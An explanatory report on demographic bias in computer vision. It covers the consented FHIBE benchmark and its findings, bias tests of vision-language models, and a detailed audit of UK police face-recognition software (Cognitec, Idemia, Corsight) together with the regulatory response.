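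Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hairstyle, facial hair and makeup, along with their pose and what they were doing. They also described the weather, the scene, the direction of the light and the height of the camera. The camera model and exposure settings came from the image files. Annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing, and marked as many as 33 points on each body, such as the elbows. Skin tone was again the least reliable label. When Sony AI's specialists checked a sample, their agreement with the recorded apparent skin tone was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.94 for facial hairstyle.

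Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington were ineligible. Sony AI planned to recruit roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but did not achieve this balance. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented.

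Groups in FHIBE also become small quickly when attributes are combined. Dividing the dataset by age band, pronouns, ancestral subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. Since there are about six images per participant, nine images may show only one or two people.

### What the models got wrong

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on FHIBE for eight tasks, including finding people and faces, locating body parts, labelling parts of the face, and face verification. They compared only groups with at least ten people and applied the Bonferroni correction. Ten people would be far too few to measure a rare error, but most of these tasks use graded scores, such as how closely a box fits a face, and graded scores need fewer observations.

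The models most often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. These were only tendencies, and the supplementary tables of *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) show that two face detectors gave quite different results on the same photographs. The detectors' scores, which run from 0 to 1, reflect both how many faces they found and how well the boxes fitted.

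| Skin type | VI (darkest) | V | IV | III | II | I (lightest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RetinaFace | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Face verification worked better for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The next table gives the share of same-person pairs that three systems matched at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

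| Group | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns "she/her" | 719 | 60% | 87% | 97% |
| Pronouns "he/him" | 795 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Darkest skin (VI) | 412 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Lightest skin (I) | 69 | 60% | 83% | 94% |
| Oceanian ancestry | 11 | 58% | 72% | 75% |

The gap between women and men falls from 22 points to 2 with a better system. The row for Oceania is nearly worthless because it comes from only 126 pairs from 11 people, and the published margins of error are 22 or 23 points either way.

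The other rows also need caution. Xiang and colleagues appear to have set the threshold separately within each group, so the table can't show whether one group would suffer more false matches under a common threshold. They used at most 3,000 different-person pairs per group. A false match rate of 0.1% therefore allows at most three false matches, so each threshold depends on a handful of pairs.

### Tracing a gap to hair

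Xiang and colleagues looked for explanations of a model's scores by training decision trees to predict the score on each image from recorded features such as hair, pose and lighting. A decision tree repeatedly splits the images by a simple question, such as whether any hair is visible. The features that best separate high scores from low ones are possible causes. The researchers also searched for features that often occurred together with low scores.

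RetinaFace detected women's faces slightly better than men's, and a lack of visible hair was a significant factor. Men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while women without visible hair usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear. The model that labels parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly. In face verification, the researchers traced women's lower match rates to greater variety in their hairstyles, which fits the results Bhatta and colleagues got by matching photographs for hair.

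Xiang and colleagues suggest that a developer could respond by making the system handle different hairstyles instead of collecting more images of women. That might still require new training images, but they would show the same people with their hair up and down. A developer could not tell that such images were needed by counting the women in the dataset.

The records also helped investigate conflicting results from two test sets. The person detector Faster R-CNN scored higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest in FHIBE (0.92 against 0.88), but slightly lower in Meta's FACET (0.79 against 0.81). In FHIBE, the detector did better when more points on the body were visible. Among images with many visible points, its scores did not differ significantly by skin tone. Hidden body parts are therefore a plausible explanation for the conflict, although a comparison on fewer images can also miss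 a real difference.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, so the variety of women's hairstyles may correlate with something that FHIBE does not record. A stronger test would be to photograph the same volunteers with different hairstyles in the same light, and then check whether training on such pictures closes the gap.

### The price of consent, and Meta's alternatives

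Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318 of them, which works out to roughly $30 per usable image. Quality checks, legal work and software added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the time of the 25 staff. At the same rate, collecting one usable image per person for 100 groups of 300 people would cost around $900,000 before fixed costs.

Paying people also attracted fraud. Sony AI removed 3,848 images suspected of showing someone other than the sender. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants, staff found 14 whose pictures were online, so they estimate that about 3.5% of the participants left at that stage were suspect. Recruiters had offered higher pay to hard-to-find groups, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to pose as members of those groups.

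FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those from the web. People tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame, and many models scored higher on FHIBE than on web images. A good result on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model will work with a shop camera. The terms of use forbid testing law enforcement tools with FHIBE, so it can't directly help the people whom face recognition can harm most seriously.

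Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets also pay attention to consent, while FACET uses licensed photographs without the consent of the people in them.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations 1 | Casual Conversations 2 | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | about 32,000 photographs |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | about 50,000 |
| Age and gender or pronouns | self-reported | self-reported | self-reported | annotators' judgement |
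| Skin tone | self-reported | annotators' judgement | annotators' judgement | annotators' judgement |

The first Casual Conversations dataset comes from five US cities and the second from seven countries. Both have more people than FHIBE, so they can give narrower margins of error, but they mostly show heads and shoulders indoors. FACET has far more varied scenes, but it doesn't record which pictures show the same person. It therefore can't be used to test face verification, and a tester can't tell how many different people a result is based on.

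### Models that answer questions about pictures

Xiang and colleagues also used FHIBE to test two models that handle images and text. CLIP gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people with "he/him" pronouns but only 38% of those with "she/her", as if men were the default. It often got the gender of long-haired men wrong. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what the person in a picture was convicted of, it gave toxic answers more often for men, people with darker skin, and people of African or Asian ancestry. They had chosen the prompts that drew the most answers, so this is evidence of a difference between groups but not of how often ordinary users would get toxic answers.

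The results of testing a large vision-language model can depend on how the questions are worded. In *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, Wu, Wang and colleagues ask models both direct and multiple-choice questions about pictures from FACET and UTKFace. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025), which also uses FACET, picks at random from several phrasings of each question so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

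Hirota (2025) warns in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* that image features unrelated to gender distort the results of tests for gender bias.

One way to test a system across demographic groups is to change only the face in a photo and keep the rest of the scene the same. Chen and Huang (2026) did this in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, making 480 images that covered six occupations and ten demographic groups. They asked five models to choose between two people, guess a person's social and economic position, or recommend a salary. Differences between groups persisted, so the background cannot fully explain them. But the differences varied greatly from task to task, so a model that passes one test could fail another. The set also averages only eight images for each combination of occupation and group.

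*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) compares people within a single photograph. It tests image models that highlight the part of a picture that best fits a written prompt. For each of 2,886 photographs that include both men and women, the prompt changes while the people and lighting stay the same. If the highlight moves to a different person when the prompt mentions crime, picture quality can't be the reason.

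When an image provides too little evidence for a decision, the correct response is to decline to answer. *FairLens* (2026) tests whether models do this, using 1,505 face images and questions about hiring, legal and healthcare decisions, and also checks whether they treat groups equally. Both checks are needed because a model that recommended half of each group for a job based on their faces would treat the groups equally but still give baseless advice. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* tests nine open models by gender and ethnicity on face verification, a task that does have a right answer.

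### Causes, people and places outside the test

An evaluation can show that a performance gap exists without showing what causes it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test set in which everyone who wears glasses also stands in poor light, so no analysis of that set can separate the effect of glasses from the effect of lighting. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time, in the scene, in the training data or inside the model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces some of a model's internal values to locate the source of gender bias on FACET images.

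An audit also can't detect a gap for a group it didn't record. FHIBE includes no children and nobody over 75. Sony AI asked about disability but publishes only totals for privacy reasons, so an outside tester can't check whether a face detector fails more often on disabled people. Broad categories hide differences too. Several models that outline people did best on images from Angola and worst on images from Morocco, although both countries count as Africa. More of the body was visible in the Angolan images, so this difference may come from the photographs rather than the people.

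Results from one place may not hold in another. The chest X-ray models, for example, were fair in one hospital and unfair in the next. If the employer's door works equally well for everyone at a basement entrance with steady lighting, that is weak evidence that it will do so at a branch office with a glass lobby facing the afternoon sun. The branch needs its own test, with the people who work there and at the hours when they arrive.

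## A worked audit: face search by the British police

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month through the Police National Database. An officer submits a still of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop or doorbell camera, and the software lists the most similar custody photographs. A trained operator and then an investigator check the list by eye.

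The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, is dated October 2025, and the government published it that December. It gives error rates by ethnicity, gender and age for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software police were already using.

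### The volunteers and the database

The laboratory reused photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for a test of a different product. The photographs show 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. Of the six main groups, Asian men were the smallest (45) and White men the largest (86). There were 51 Black men and 60 Black women. "Asian" here mostly means people of South Asian background, so the results are not comparable with NIST's for East Asia. The photographs include custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

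The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) comes from 3,513 searches in which the database also contained a portrait of the volunteer in the submitted picture. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) comes from another 3,914 searches in which it contained no portrait of the volunteer.

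With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But then every search for someone who isn't in the database also returns somebody. The table shows the laboratory's results at five thresholds, broken down by the demographic group of the person in the submitted picture.

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black men | FPIR, Black women |
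|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. At 0.8 it found about 99% of every ethnic group, but false positives were very uneven across groups. Lowering the threshold therefore moved the gap from missed matches to false positives.

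An audit by ethnicity alone would have missed the large difference between Black women and Black men. The 5.5% FPIR for Black people at a threshold of 0.8 combines 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women. FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

### Why an even database gave uneven errors

The even split applies to the photographs the software searched, not the ones it learned from. It removes the effect of group size described by NIST's formula, in which people face more false matches when the database holds more of their own group, because here the database held about 30,000 photographs of people of each volunteer's ethnicity and gender.

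If nearly all false positives come from a person's own group, the figures at 0.8 imply a false match rate of about 3.5 per million comparisons for Black women, 0.13 per million for Black men and 0.03 per million for White women. Multiplying each rate by the same 30,000 does not change the ratios between them.

The police database is very uneven across demographic groups. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, White men account for 69% of arrests among the six groups and Black women for 1%. If the 19 million custody photographs followed those proportions, they would include about 440 times as many photographs of White men as the test database, but only about six times as many of Black women. The false positive rate would then rise far more steeply for White men than for Black women, from a level too low for the test to measure. The test is therefore good evidence about the algorithm,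 but it can't show how large the gap is in real police searches.

Because a false positive can make someone in the database a suspect, the laboratory also looked at who ranked first in searches for people who were not in the database. It used a threshold of 0.7 and reweighted the searches in three ways: equally across the groups, by the census and by arrests.

| Searches weighted by | Black women, share of people searched for | Black women, share of top false candidates | White men, share of people searched for | White men, share of top false candidates |
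|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 17% | 37% | 17% | 4% |
| Census | 2% | 15% | 43% | 16% |
| Arrests | 1% | 9% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. The mix does matter, since White men's share of the false candidates rises from 4% to 29%. But in every row, Black women's share of the false candidates is at least twice their share of the searches, while White men's is less than half of theirs. A search policy that offsets the algorithm's bias in the totals doesn't help the Black women who appear on the lists.

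### How much 60 people can support

The 3,914 searches for people absent from the database came from only 401 faces, about ten searches each. For Black women, the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which puts their FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 between about 5% and 15%. That standard error is twice what about 590 independent searches would produce, so some of the women probably had repeated false positives while most had none.

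The gap itself is clear. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rates for Black men and White people, and differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The ratio is much less certain. The 0.04% rate for White people has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as it would if only one person had a false positive. Dividing Black people's 5.5% by 0.04% gives a ratio of nearly 140, but a false positive for one more White volunteer could have halved it, and with no false positives among White volunteers it would have been infinite. At a threshold of 0.75, where there are more errors to count, Black people's rate is about ten times White people's.

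The pictures were also better than most police stills. The faces were large and in focus, and everyone except the selfie-takers faced the camera, so the test can't show how the groups would compare on a blurred picture from a car park.

### Idemia on the same photographs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the searches with software from the French company Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen for its new face-matching service. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind in any group.

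Differences in error rates can appear only at thresholds that produce errors, so the laboratory also tested thresholds outside that range. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where their overall false positive rates were about equal.

| Algorithm and threshold | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
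| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

Idemia's results were much more even across demographic groups, and its lower overall error rate doesn't explain this. The people and photographs were the same, so the difference must come from how the companies built their software. Still, at a very strict threshold of 7,727, Idemia found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

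The perfect result also needs some caution, because the laboratory used the same searches to identify the error-free range and to report the result. A blurred still would lower the scores for correct matches, and a database of 19 million would raise the highest score for a wrong one. In the published figures, raising the threshold by about 140 points roughly halves Idemia's false positives. If that trend continued, a threshold of 3,500 would produce a false positive in about one in 300 searches of a database of 19 million. This is a crude extrapolation, but the rate would still be far lower than Cognitec's.

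### Corsight in the street

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, found that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026. The National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that month, after testing another company's product on video of the same volunteers. Each volunteer had walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times.

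The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to produce more errors to count, then divided the false alert rates by 10 or 100 to estimate the rates for watchlists of realistic size. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. Around 35,000 people passed the cameras during one eight-hour session on Oxford Street, so at that rate there would be about six false alerts.

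Recognition rates at 55 ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference that could be due to chance. They varied slightly more between days and places, from 84% to 93%.

This threshold produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, and an Asian man and a Black man one each. The laboratory judged the system equitable at 55. At 50 there were 21 false alerts from ten people, none of them White. The laboratory judged the system equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 1,800, but not with one of 18,000.

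### When a gap counts as equitable

Under the October 2025 reports, a system was equitable if its performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation had no real consequence for the people concerned. The Cognitec report sets out these criteria but does not give an overall verdict. The March 2026 report words the criteria differently, defining a system as equitable unless a statistically significant gap has consequences that matter. The laboratory borrows a limit from police guidance, which suggests that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert.

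This limit explains the split verdict at 50. The estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375 with the larger watchlist and 1 in 3,750 with the smaller one. A shorter watchlist makes false alerts rarer for everyone but does not change Black women's share of them. The criterion therefore caps the error rate of the worst-served group.

Treating "not statistically significant" as equitable is harder to defend. With few people and few errors, a significance test easily misses a real gap. Suppose that one Black woman in 50 resembled someone on the watchlist closely enough to set off alerts. A sample of 60 Black women would include no such woman about 30% of the time. Testing the same software on fewer volunteers would make it more likely to pass.

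As the laboratory points out, equality can't be proved exactly, so testing for it requires some rule for small differences. A better rule would set the highest acceptable rate in advance and require the whole margin of error to fall below it. For Corsight at 55 with 18,000 faces, the estimate for Black women is 1 in 1,200, but the margin of error extends to roughly 1 in 400, so the result would not establish that the system met the limit of 1 in 1,000. With 1,800 faces, it would pass comfortably.

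The same rule would also make the failing verdict at 50 less certain, because the margin of error there includes rates below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory needs more volunteers to reach a firm verdict on the larger watchlist at either threshold.

### Whether training data was the cause

None of the three reports describes the companies' training images. Too few photographs of Black women in training could explain Cognitec's high false match rate for them, but so could its choice of network, loss or settings. Idemia's better results show that a developer can largely avoid the gap on the test photographs, but not that Idemia did so by collecting training images more widely.

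The tests therefore can't show that coverage is the cause. Showing that would require comparing two versions of one product that differ only in their training images, as it would for the gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru audited. A police force can choose a product without knowing the cause, but a developer needs to know it before deciding whether to spend money on new images.

### The threshold the police chose

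The published documents don't state the threshold police used with Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* says only that at the police setting the software would return the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. The laboratory measured this rate as 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police must have used a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large. The *Summary* describes this mildly, as a greater chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

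In December 2025 the Guardian reported that police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024, citing documents it had seen with the newsroom Liberty Investigates. They had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

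The complaint has some merit, since an investigator who gets no candidates may have nowhere else to look. But the fall is far larger than expected from the laboratory results, where even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered TPIR only from 99% to 92%. Either real police stills score much lower than the volunteers' photographs, or many of the lost candidates were the wrong people. To find out which, police would need to count how many of the extra candidates were correct.

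The case for the lower threshold also depends on the people who check the list. The *Summary* stresses that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that officers must look for corroboration before acting. The laboratory did not test how well they do this, which is hard because the software has already picked out the faces that look most like the suspect.

### The regulator, the inspectors and the new law

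The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before it responded. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO was one of five bodies that oversaw police face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, and the government itself considered the arrangement inefficient.

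The ICO has since audited individual forces. In March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that Essex Police had paused live face recognition after finding possible risks of inaccuracy and bias. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reported that the regulator was still pressing forces to follow its recommendations in August.

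When the Home Office published the Cognitec results, it said it had already bought a replacement algorithm and expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, says forces will be able to adopt the new algorithm from 2027. It also calls the algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory made. If this is Idemia's algorithm, as the earlier documents indicate, the laboratory found no errors within one range of thresholds, using good photographs of 401 people, but found gaps outside that range.

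The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's account, summarises the inspectors' November report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

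These failures were in the checks that the Home Office had cited as protection against the algorithm's bias. The inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Someone whose photograph should no longer be in the database can therefore come up as a suspect.

The inspectors reported that no comprehensive law governs the technology, though the government had announced one a week earlier. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and a single independent oversight body, which in extreme cases could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use face recognition only where it is proportionate and based on intelligence, and any product would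 need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

These are still plans, and the Home Office's announcement doesn't define what a product must achieve to pass. The government intends to write a legal code of practice with the new body, which could set a maximum error rate for every group and a minimum number of people to test. If the code adopted the laboratory's current criteria instead, a product could pass despite a large gap between groups, as long as the test was small enough.
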